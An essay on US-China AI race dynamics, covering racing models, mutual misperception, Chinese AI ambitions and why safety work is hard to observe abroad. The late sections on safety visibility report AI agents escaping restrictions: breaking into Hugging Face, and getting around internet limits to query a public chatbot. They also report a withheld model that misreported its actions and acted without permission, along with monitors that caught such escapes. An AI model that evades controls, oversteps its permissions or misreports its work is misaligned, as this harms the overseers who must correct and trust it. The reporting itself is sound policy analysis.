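Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) found this in *Racing to the Precipice*, which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest total of skill and speed wins, and its level of safety, *s*, is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, or how much each would mind losing.

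Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by *d*. The follower can win by cutting its safety to just below *s* − *d*, and would then score about *s* − *d* on average. If it let the leader win, it would score (1 − *e*)*s*. So the follower will cut its safety and overtake unless:

*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader can make the same calculation, so it lowers its safety to *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, safety falls to 0.5, and the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. If the teams have equal skill, safety falls to zero.

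A follower that doesn't know the leader's skill can't tell how much safety it would have to give up to win, or whether any cut would be enough, so it may take a large risk and still lose. Armstrong and his coauthors found that the danger grew as teams learned more about each other's capabilities and their own. A's spies might therefore make the world less safe by reporting accurately that B is a month behind. More teams and more enmity could also raise the danger.

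In that model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can wait. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait in the hope of learning more. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Each state scores 0 for winning, −1 for a disaster and −*e* for losing, where *e* is less than 1, so both would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

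Making a technology safer can raise the total risk of disaster in one case that Stafford and colleagues work through, where one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low. If the most powerful version of the technology has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, the states can settle into a pattern in which neither uses it. If engineers reduce that chance to just under 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage, and the total risk rises. Once a technology is safe enough, further improvements do reduce the total risk, and that point comes sooner when enmity is high.

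Stafford and colleagues also find that close competitors are sometimes safer. If enmity is moderate, or the state behind has little chance of winning, that state holds back, and the risk rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it has no other way to win, and the risk falls when it draws level. They compare this second state to a runner who is close enough to win, but only by cheating. The long lead that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want could therefore make the country behind more reckless, and a disaster there would harm both countries.

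The two models disagree about level races, probably because a state that can wait doesn't have to choose between an unsafe system and defeat. What a government should conclude from them depends on whether its engineers would use the extra time to learn. Stafford and colleagues also report the least dangerous of their model's stable outcomes, so real rivals could do worse.

Neither model includes doubt about the rival's motives. In the version by Stafford and colleagues, each state also knows exactly how much the other has learned. The models therefore show that well-informed states can take terrible risks if they dislike losing enough. An enemy image could make this worse without distorting any probability estimate, because people who think the rival is monstrous will also think losing to it is worse. Higher enmity never reduces the risk of disaster in this model, and often increases it.

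Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) are more hopeful in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally. These assumptions are the usual reasons for racing, but they also make a race dangerous. Like Rendall and colleagues, they think a race could lead to war or loss of control, and they also warn that the winner's new power could undermine democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

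*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) starts from a bleaker game, in which each side is tempted to cheat. In the worked example, A would face this temptation if racing alone were worth 5 to it instead of 3. A would then do better by racing, however much it trusted B. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or systems that pursue the wrong goals, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. So the choice of game depends partly on how seriously officials take those dangers. A government that expects to control whatever it builds is more likely to be tempted to cheat.

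Restraint may also become harder to sustain with time. In the model from RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in every period until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, it can comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Expecting to share in any catastrophe gives a state some reason not to cheat, but not enough unless the other side can detect and punish cheating. The closer AGI seems, the less time is left for punishment. Two governments could therefore start racing because their engineers reported faster progress, even if their opinions of each other hadn't changed.

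*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a RAND game called Breakwater, which also puts people in these positions. RAND designed it to study when a competitor might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI program, how players' beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so the game can't yet show how likely such an attack is.

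People in a game can misread each other, unlike the players in a mathematical model. Breakwater could help separate uncertainty from bias if its organizers truthfully told some teams that their rival wanted only to be safe. If those teams attacked as often as the others, doubt about the rival's motives could not be the main reason for the attacks.

### What uncertainty leaves unexplained

A's officials can use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs, but it gives them no reason to start out 70 percent sure of B. Jervis notes that after the First World War, France consistently saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did. France had good reasons, including its border with Germany. Similarly, Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to match a new American weapon, while Russia might. Decades of alliance justify some of that difference. But officials who learned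 their starting beliefs from schoolbooks and speeches that painted the rival as an enemy could reason perfectly from then on and still reach biased conclusions.

Some officials also show no uncertainty. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that the treaty creating NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression, and he applied the biblical saying "The guilty flee when no man pursueth" to any nation that felt threatened by it. He may have said this to win over the senators, who had to approve the treaty. Taken at his word, though, he had ruled out a peaceful Soviet Union that feared the alliance, a possibility that a merely unsure official would have left open.

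By the mid-1970s, according to Jervis, 36 percent of American military officers thought that Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed only about whether Moscow wanted to conquer the world or just to expand. The change could have come from new evidence about Soviet conduct or from a new mood in Washington. A model of rational uncertainty can fit either explanation with the right choice of numbers, so testing it requires independent evidence of how cautious and reckless states behave, and hardly any exists for AI.

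The example also assumes that B is either careful or not as a whole, but B's government may not know which of its own laboratories are careful. RAND points out that a state can't prove to a rival that it is complying with an agreement if it can't see what its own AI industry is doing. B's leaders could then give A wrong answers even if they answered every question honestly.

Finally, officials can estimate every probability sensibly and still leave out the best option. In 1903, a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway toward Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favored building. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Officials who compare only winning an AI race with losing it likewise leave out the possibility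 that neither country races, and better information about the rival would not correct this.

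## Do the United States and China misread each other's AI programs?

The chance that the United States and China could agree not to race depends partly on whether both are racing now. Many American officials believe China is trying to build superintelligence first, but several scholars disagree. Chinese beliefs about the American program have received less attention, at least in English.

A government can misjudge how advanced a rival's program is or what the program is for. The first mistake is easier to check, because outsiders can test the models a country releases.

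### What Chinese military authors saw in American AI

Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University studied Chinese views on military AI in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025). He searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title and found 140, published between 1988 and 2022 and totaling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Military officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them. Zeng reviewed every article and used software to find the most common words.

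Ninety of the articles, or about 64 percent, mentioned the United States. Russia, Israel, Japan and Britain also appeared, but the articles named the United States more often than all other countries combined. The writers treated it as both a threat and a model. In 2017 Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote that Washington was trying to widen its lead over potential opponents and that "being backward means being under the control of others". Other writers studied American programs in detail for ideas that China could copy.

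Dulles had no wish to imitate Moscow, but the Chinese authors feared American AI partly because they admired it.

The Chinese authors also thought China was behind. One group called its progress in military AI "relatively lagging behind", and another argued that it trailed Israel and Russia as well in putting AI to practical use. In the same years, some Americans were warning that China was winning or had already won. The Pentagon's former software chief said in 2021 that the contest was over. The Chinese authors were closer to the truth, since American companies still had the strongest models. But people on both sides had a reason to say their own country was behind, because a defense engineer who says so is also making a case for a bigger budget.

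A few Chinese writers disagreed with the enthusiasts. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the armed forces. They worried that AI would make the army less effective, not that the army would lose control of AI. An American who read only the enthusiasts would not have known that anyone in China was arguing for patience.

### From the Third Offset to China's 2017 plan

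The oldest of the 140 articles, from 1988, described American computer systems that helped commanders make decisions, and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Few of the others appeared before 2015.

In late 2014, Chuck Hagel, the American defense secretary, announced the Third Offset strategy, a plan to preserve America's military edge with new technology. Many Chinese strategists took it as an attempt to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. That was a fair reading, because the strategy was meant to keep the United States ahead of other advanced militaries.

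AlphaGo came next. Built by the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016 and China's Ke Jie the following year. It had no military purpose, but the most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles explained how it worked and what an army might do with the same methods. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote that article, argued elsewhere that an army could catch up in older technologies by buying equipment or by steady effort. He thought AI was different: "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". Aschenbrenner made a similar argument to Americans eight years later.

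Also in 2016, the White House published a report, *Preparing for the Future of AI*, and a companion research plan. Many Chinese strategists thought these meant that Washington was making AI a national strategy. In July 2017, China's State Council issued its own New Generation AI Development Plan. Its many aims included making China a world leader in AI by 2030 and using AI in military command. Some foreign analysts noticed that its goals and many of its details resembled those in the American documents.

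The Chinese strategists may have read too much into the White House reports. The Obama administration produced them a few months before it left office, and its successor was free to ignore them. Officials used to five-year plans could have mistaken a set of recommendations for a settled plan.

China's plan then alarmed Americans. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces American fears of losing an AI race to that year. Zeng adds that American analysts often oversimplified Chinese strategy as a top-down master plan, and that many people called for a similar "whole-of-nation" effort in the United States. Chinese officials had partly copied their approach from Americans.

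The timing of these plans is consistent with a spiral but does not alone establish that one country's plans caused the other's. Zeng notes that some Chinese AI initiatives predate 2016. AI research was advancing quickly around the world, so Chinese officers would probably have taken an interest even if Washington had published nothing. A similar count of articles from a country that is not a rival of the United States, such as France, would show how much of the growth came from interest in the technology itself.

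Later Chinese moves are just as hard to interpret. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes several of them as retaliation for American chip controls. The limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two materials that chipmakers need, do look like retaliation. But Werner also includes a $47.5 billion fund for the Chinese chip industry, announced in May 2024. It was the third such fund, and China started the first in 2014, long before the controls.

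### What the Lancaster study leaves out

Zeng used only published articles, not secret or internal documents, so he does not present them as the Chinese military's official position. Analysts have few alternatives to such articles. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Chinese military has released no official guidance on how it would use AI in war, and the official definitions of its key terms are deliberately vague.

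His search also favored enthusiasts, since an officer who sees little value in AI is unlikely to write an article about it. He looked only for military articles, so the study is not evidence of what Chinese companies or economic planners want. Word counts also show how much attention the writers gave the United States, but not whether they thought it would attack China or lose control of its own systems.

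The sample also ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Zeng (2025) describes how ChatGPT's success made Chinese observers anxious about falling behind but also raised fears about ideology and regime security. Beijing responded with rules on generative AI. An American could easily misread those rules as proof either that China shares American worries about losing control of AI or that it cares only about censorship.

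The abstract of *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, published by Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that China must improve its ability to fight using AI in order to "defend national security effectively when necessary". An American officer would describe the Pentagon's program the same way. The spiral model predicts this pattern, though a government planning an attack would also call its weapons defensive.

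China's military AI program is real, however. CSET researchers have examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. These are better evidence than journal articles because they show what the military is trying to buy. In a *Foreign Affairs* article, three CSET researchers describe a rapid push to bring AI into China's military modernization. The article is listed on CSET's page for *China's AI Arsenal* (2026).

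### The case that China is not racing to superintelligence

In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to" AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Much of the case for such a program depends on China also racing to AGI.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as the justification.

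The story could be true even if only Americans tell it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger when it is about what the Chinese government has planned and paid for.

China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through existing industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic change. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does mention AGI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" toward it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed the world over decades and did not give one country permanent control of the world. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an English translation can make a Chinese document sound more ambitious than it is.

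A state that wanted to reach superintelligence quickly would also need to gather a huge number of chips in a few places. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to do this. China would also have far fewer chips to gather. A paper from the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, cites estimates that the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while the Chinese company Huawei would produce between 62,000 and 160,000. Hudson had a reason to stress the gap, because the paper argues for keeping chips from China, and the figures leave out smuggled chips and those that Washington allows Nvidia to sell to China. But Chinese executives described a similar gap at a Beijing conference in January 2026, putting American computing infrastructure at ten to a hundred times the size of China's, according to The Decoder's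 *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

These figures are better evidence of what China can do than of what it wants. A government with few chips might badly want superintelligence and be trying to get more chips for that reason. There is also some evidence of greater ambition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites an announcement by the state-owned Bank of China of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment, and a report that Beijing had told leading AI figures to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons. A government that treats AI as a strategic industry might take both steps whether or not it was aiming for superintelligence.

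### The evidence that it is

The argument that China is not racing is weakest for Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

Chinese AI companies expanded their plans in 2026. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in AGI, and that Zhipu intended to spend the proceeds of a stock market listing on the same goal. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, wants to establish a long-term organization in China to pursue AGI. But he also thinks China's advantage may lie in smaller, cheaper models that do everyday work reliably, according to NDTV's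 *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*.

By November 2026, Chinese developers were talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Yao called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies seem to jacquesthibs to have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

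That distinction may not matter much. Many researchers expect AGI to become superintelligence by improving itself, so a company working on self-improving AI could move toward superintelligence without believing in it. The risk of losing control also depends on what engineers build, regardless of what their managers call it.

Chinese officials had also changed their tone. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. The article also reports that Chinese developers did not intend to slow down while American companies improved their models. Some engineers thought an AI catastrophe was too remote to worry about while their models still trailed the American ones.

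Two months later, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for slowing down. But the article weakens Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's 2025 claim that most of China's influential advisers did not see AGI as an imminent possibility. At least some people close to power now take superintelligence seriously, and they could respond by trying to prevent it or to build it first.

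So the answer depends on what an American means by "racing". Chinese companies are racing to catch up with American ones, and the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the best Chinese models are only about 3 percent behind on performance. Some of those companies want to build AGI or something more capable. The Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI and sees it as part of its rivalry with Washington. But there is no good public evidence that the government is running a crash program to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries. The commission's proposal relied on the claim that such a program exists more than on the other claims, and that claim went beyond the evidence in 2024. In late 2026, it is more accurate to say that the Chinese government does not appear to be racing to AGI than to say that China is not.

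### Did Americans assume that China thinks as they do?

Mirror imaging could explain why so many Americans believed the strongest version of the claim. In Washington and Silicon Valley, the usual view is that developers can reach AGI by training larger models on more chips, and many also think that whoever gets there first will gain a lasting advantage. An American who assumes that Chinese leaders see AI this way will read China's 2017 goal of leading the world by 2030 as a plan for superintelligence. Transformer describes American policymakers as projecting their own hopes and fears onto China.

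Chinese scientists disagree more about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing AGI institute, doubts that larger language models will be enough and argues that true AGI will need to interact with the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, also thinks AGI needs a body. The analyst's mistake here would resemble the one American experts made about India's nuclear tests in 1998, but it would cause alarm rather than false comfort.

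But an American official could support a crash program without making this mistake. In January 2025, Axios reported that senior Biden administration officials, speaking on background, said they calculated every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". Some may have been sure that China was racing toward AGI, while others may have thought such a race unlikely but too dangerous to ignore, as the uncertainty account would predict.

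Chinese officials could misread Washington too. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

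The American administration was divided over whether to race to superintelligence, though a reader in Beijing could naturally have concluded that it was racing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wanted the world to run on American chips and software, and thought it better for Chinese companies to depend on American chips than to learn to make their own. Sacks did want American dominance, but a Chinese official who expected him to seek it through a crash program would have misunderstood him.

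Each side has sometimes underestimated the other's AI progress rather than exaggerated the threat. Zeng writes that American progress, from AlphaGo to ChatGPT, repeatedly shocked Chinese strategists, which means they had underestimated it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which surprised many Americans who had thought China was far behind. These surprises fit the uncertainty account better than biased perception alone. Bias may still affect what each side believes about the other's aims, since mistakes about aims are much harder to discover from a new model.

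### Who gains from the story of a race

Some people who describe a race may know they are exaggerating. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim examined this in *When the chips are down*, the 2026 paper behind the Transformer article. They argue that technology companies have used fear of China to win a wide range of policies, including military contracts and lighter regulation.

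In the clearest and earliest case, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, according to the *New Yorker*. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

AI companies and investors continued to cite competition with China in policy debates. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules on the material it trains models on. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Anthropic and Google making similar appeals to competition in their comments. In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring companies to test their most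 powerful models before release would "let China take the lead on AI".

Companies have also used the same fear to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States must restrict chip sales to win, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. They can't both be right about what would slow China down, and each company would benefit from the policy it recommends. If fear of China were driving their positions, they should have found it easier to agree on a response.

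A person can profit from a belief and still hold it sincerely. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essays, and it invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. He may have expected to profit from alarm, or he may have believed what he had written and invested accordingly. Werner thinks many investors and contractors are protecting their income, but in the early writings of Altman and Dario Amodei she finds a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest.

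Motives are easier to judge when people speak in private or act on their beliefs against their own interests. An executive who warned Congress about China while telling investors that Chinese companies were no threat would probably be exaggerating. One who accepted strict inspections of his own laboratories to keep models away from Chinese spies would be more believable. The Biden officials' remarks to Axios are weaker evidence of sincerity, because officials who speak to reporters on background usually want something printed.

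*When the chips are down* also has a point of view, since it favors more cooperation with China. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supported CSET and RAND, two of the institutions that the article says helped to shape Biden's policy. That connection gives Transformer a reason to go easy on them, so naming them counts somewhat in its favor.

Chinese authors have interests too. An executive who complains about a chip shortage may want state support or want Washington to relax its controls, and a state newspaper has a strong incentive to report that China is catching up. An American analyst could form an alarming view of China from the newspaper or a reassuring one from the executive, and both might be misleading.

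### What the public trusts

Leaders may share their public's picture of a rival, as Boulding thought, or find that picture hard to contradict. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries which governments they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own government, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Americans were less confident in their own government than most, with 44 percent trusting it to regulate AI effectively and 47 percent not.

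The survey did not include China, so it cannot show whether the two publics hold mirror images of each other. The question was also about regulation, and a respondent might think China regulates AI strictly but still fear how its army would use it.

### The records that would settle it

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts two American mistakes about a rival's weapons. They show what kind of record could settle whether the United States and China misread each other's AI programs. In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Army and Navy disagreed, but their views had little effect. In 1961, an American intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States about forty.

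The other mistake concerns the original Manhattan Project and is relevant to anyone who names a new program after it. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb thought they were racing Germany. But in June 1942, Hitler decided against a crash program, because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years and he needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The Americans were wrong about Germany, but according to the Bulletin article, they were right to go ahead in 1942 given how little they knew.

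Counting missiles was enough to correct the first mistake. The German records corrected the second because they showed what Hitler had decided and why. Counting Chinese chips would not be enough to correct a mistake about superintelligence, since it would show how fast China could develop AI but not what its leaders intended to build.

The equivalent Chinese records would be minutes of meetings at which the top leadership discussed AGI, orders telling companies what to build, and documents allocating chips among military, scientific and commercial projects. If the leaders ordered a secret program to reach superintelligence first, the commission was right and Ó hÉigeartaigh was wrong. If they discussed AGI mainly as a way to raise productivity, the American claim was a mistake about Chinese aims. Drafts of the 2017 plan would also help. If the drafters asked for more money each time Washington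 published a report, the case for a spiral would be stronger. It would be weaker if the plan was nearly complete before 2016.

American records would show what kind of mistake it was. The most useful would be intelligence estimates that gave a probability for a Chinese crash program and listed the evidence for it. An estimate of 10 percent, followed by a decision that even 10 percent was too dangerous, would suggest uncertainty. A confident estimate based mostly on American ideas about AGI would suggest mirror imaging. Private doubts among analysts, while companies and officials who stood to gain talked up the threat in public, would suggest deliberate exaggeration.

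## Why a state's AI safety measures are hard to see from abroad

Foreign officials can get some idea of how fast a rival's AI program could move by counting its chips, but they learn very little from this about how carefully its engineers work. Even unbiased officials with good spies could know the program's size and still have to guess whether anyone there tests the models properly.

### What outsiders can and can't see

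Companies want customers to know what their models can do, so they release the models and publish test scores. Rivals can download an open-weight model and try it. Data centers are visible from orbit, and reporters write about the contracts behind them. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* lists several of Anthropic's recent computing deals, including $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, all drawn from press reports.

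Safety work leaves much less visible evidence. If engineers spend four months checking whether a model deceives its users, the result may be a file on a company server. When the model comes out, a foreigner may not be able to tell it from one that nobody checked.

Safety work can even look like a push for more capability. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded a monitoring system that examines every small piece of text its models produce during training. Eastmoney's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, gives the company's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. An analyst looking at satellite photographs would count chips bought for monitoring as part of a bigger AI program.

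The table applies the same reasoning to six common measures. Its entries are illustrative.

| Measure | What a foreigner can see | How somebody could fake it | How a rival could misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Nothing, unless the developer publishes results | Publish only the tests that the model passed | Silence means there were no tests |
| Restricted access | Who may use the model and who may not | Cite safety when the motive is commercial | An attempt to keep foreigners behind |
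| Training pause | An announcement, and perhaps a later release | Carry on under another project name | A technical failure, or a trick to slow others down |
| Release withheld | A missing product | Cancel a disappointing model and blame safety | A company in trouble |
| Security hardening | Fewer leaks, and advertisements for security staff | Announce upgrades that no outsider can inspect | Concealment of a dangerous project |
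| Licensing rule | The text of the rule and the names of approved companies | Approve every applicant | Censorship, or protection for local companies |

### Why the work stays out of sight

When a safety measure works, often nothing happens that another state could observe. Yang Chen reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and that researchers took about a week to discover it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company already had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do, but had underestimated the system and had not used them in that test. If it had used them, the agents might never have reached Hugging Face, and there would have been no break-in for anyone in Beijing to hear about.

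Accident counts are misleading because outsiders don't see the failures a laboratory catches. Suppose a laboratory has *n* dangerous failures a year and catches a share *c* of them before they cause harm outside it. Outsiders then see only *n*(1 − *c*) accidents. A laboratory with ten failures that catches 90 percent of them has one visible accident, and so does a laboratory with two failures that catches half. A foreign analyst who sees only the accidents can't tell a risky program with good safeguards from a less risky one with poor safeguards.

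A developer that reports its near misses may also look worse than one that hides them. In September, an OpenAI agent got around the company's internet restrictions and sent a question to a public chatbot. OpenAI said its new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026), from the Chinese news portal Ifeng. A hurried reader abroad would have seen another escape, but the quick detection also suggests that OpenAI's monitoring had improved since July.

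Developers often can't explain a precaution without revealing what a model can do. On August 7, OpenAI said its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks on the company's own scale. Eastmoney explains that a model at this level could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI gave this as a reason for stricter controls, but a foreign intelligence service would also have read it as news about a weapon. When OpenAI announced a training pause later that month, the Cailian reporter called the announcement the latest American fashion for showing off powerful models.

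Disclosing details can also expose weaknesses. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. An outsider can't tell whether that is nearly all of them without knowing how many remain. A full list of the vulnerabilities would show this, but it would also help attackers.

Protecting AI models from theft also hides a laboratory's safety practices, whether good or bad. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make it harder to steal their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The isolation also makes it harder for a foreign government to learn how Anthropic tests those models. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people who want rival countries to be able to check each other's progress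 could argue against the highest level of cybersecurity. But a spy who can read a laboratory's safety tests may also be able to copy its models' weights.

Chinese state media already treat security against the theft of AI model weights as hostile. In September 2026, a Global Times editorial accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a hidden agenda against China. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) lists the three measures the editorial objected to, including stronger security at AI companies to prevent such theft. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei presented the measures as a way to widen America's lead. But the same security would also keep out criminals, and a Chinese laboratory worried about theft would adopt it too.

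As RAND pointed out, a government may not know what its own AI industry is doing. Delaney concedes that many independent companies make key decisions in the United States, so if a Chinese diplomat asked an American official about a company's training pause, the official might know only what the company had announced.

Even basic facts about a company can be in dispute. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it and said research leaders in each field now reported to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). Foreign analysts read at about the same time that OpenAI had paused training for safety and that it might have closed its main safety team, and they had no good way to check either report.

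Language is another barrier, and a higher one for Americans. In *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise (2024) observes that Chinese media quickly translate interviews with people like Sam Altman, while English speakers seldom follow Chinese debates about AI governance. The article translates a Beijing discussion among people who had just helped to draft an international statement on red lines for AI, including Xue Lan, who frequently advises the Chinese government. Without a translation, an American who reads no Chinese could have missed the discussion.

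Chinese safety measures are hard to interpret even in translation, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework covers both loss of control, such as AI copying itself, and false and illegal content. An American who hears that a Chinese company has passed a "safety" review therefore can't tell whether reviewers checked that the model stays under control or that it avoids forbidden political topics.

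The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", can also mislead Chinese readers about American rules. Hu Dingkun (2026), in *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, a commentary in China's official Science and Technology Daily, complains that Washington restricts foreign access to advanced models in the name of *anquan*. He describes export controls that for a time barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models, and a limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the American government. He thinks the real aim was to create a technology gap. A limited release could both prevent misuse and give Americans a head start, so he could not have told from the list of approved users which purpose mattered more.

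### How Chinese readers took the American pauses

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused *reinforcement learning*, a training stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest reinforcement learning run was still on hold. In late September it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without the user's permission.

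Much of the Chinese business press reported these decisions without suspicion. Yang described the August pause as the first of its kind at OpenAI and thought it might slow the company down and affect its plans to sell shares. The Cailian reporter, after his joke about showing off, went through the new safeguards in detail. In September, Ifeng gave OpenAI's reasons for withholding the model and noted that large developers rarely do this. *OpenAI推迟模型发布，凸显人工智能安全的竞争成本*, on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost, described the decision as a sign that controlling a model's behavior was becoming a direct bottleneck in AI development.

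Chinese officials and state media were much more hostile, but mostly to an essay Amodei published on September 12, which called for a slower pace and tighter limits on China's access to chips. When a reporter asked about the essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). His answer concerned the essay, so it is not evidence that Beijing disbelieved OpenAI's pause.

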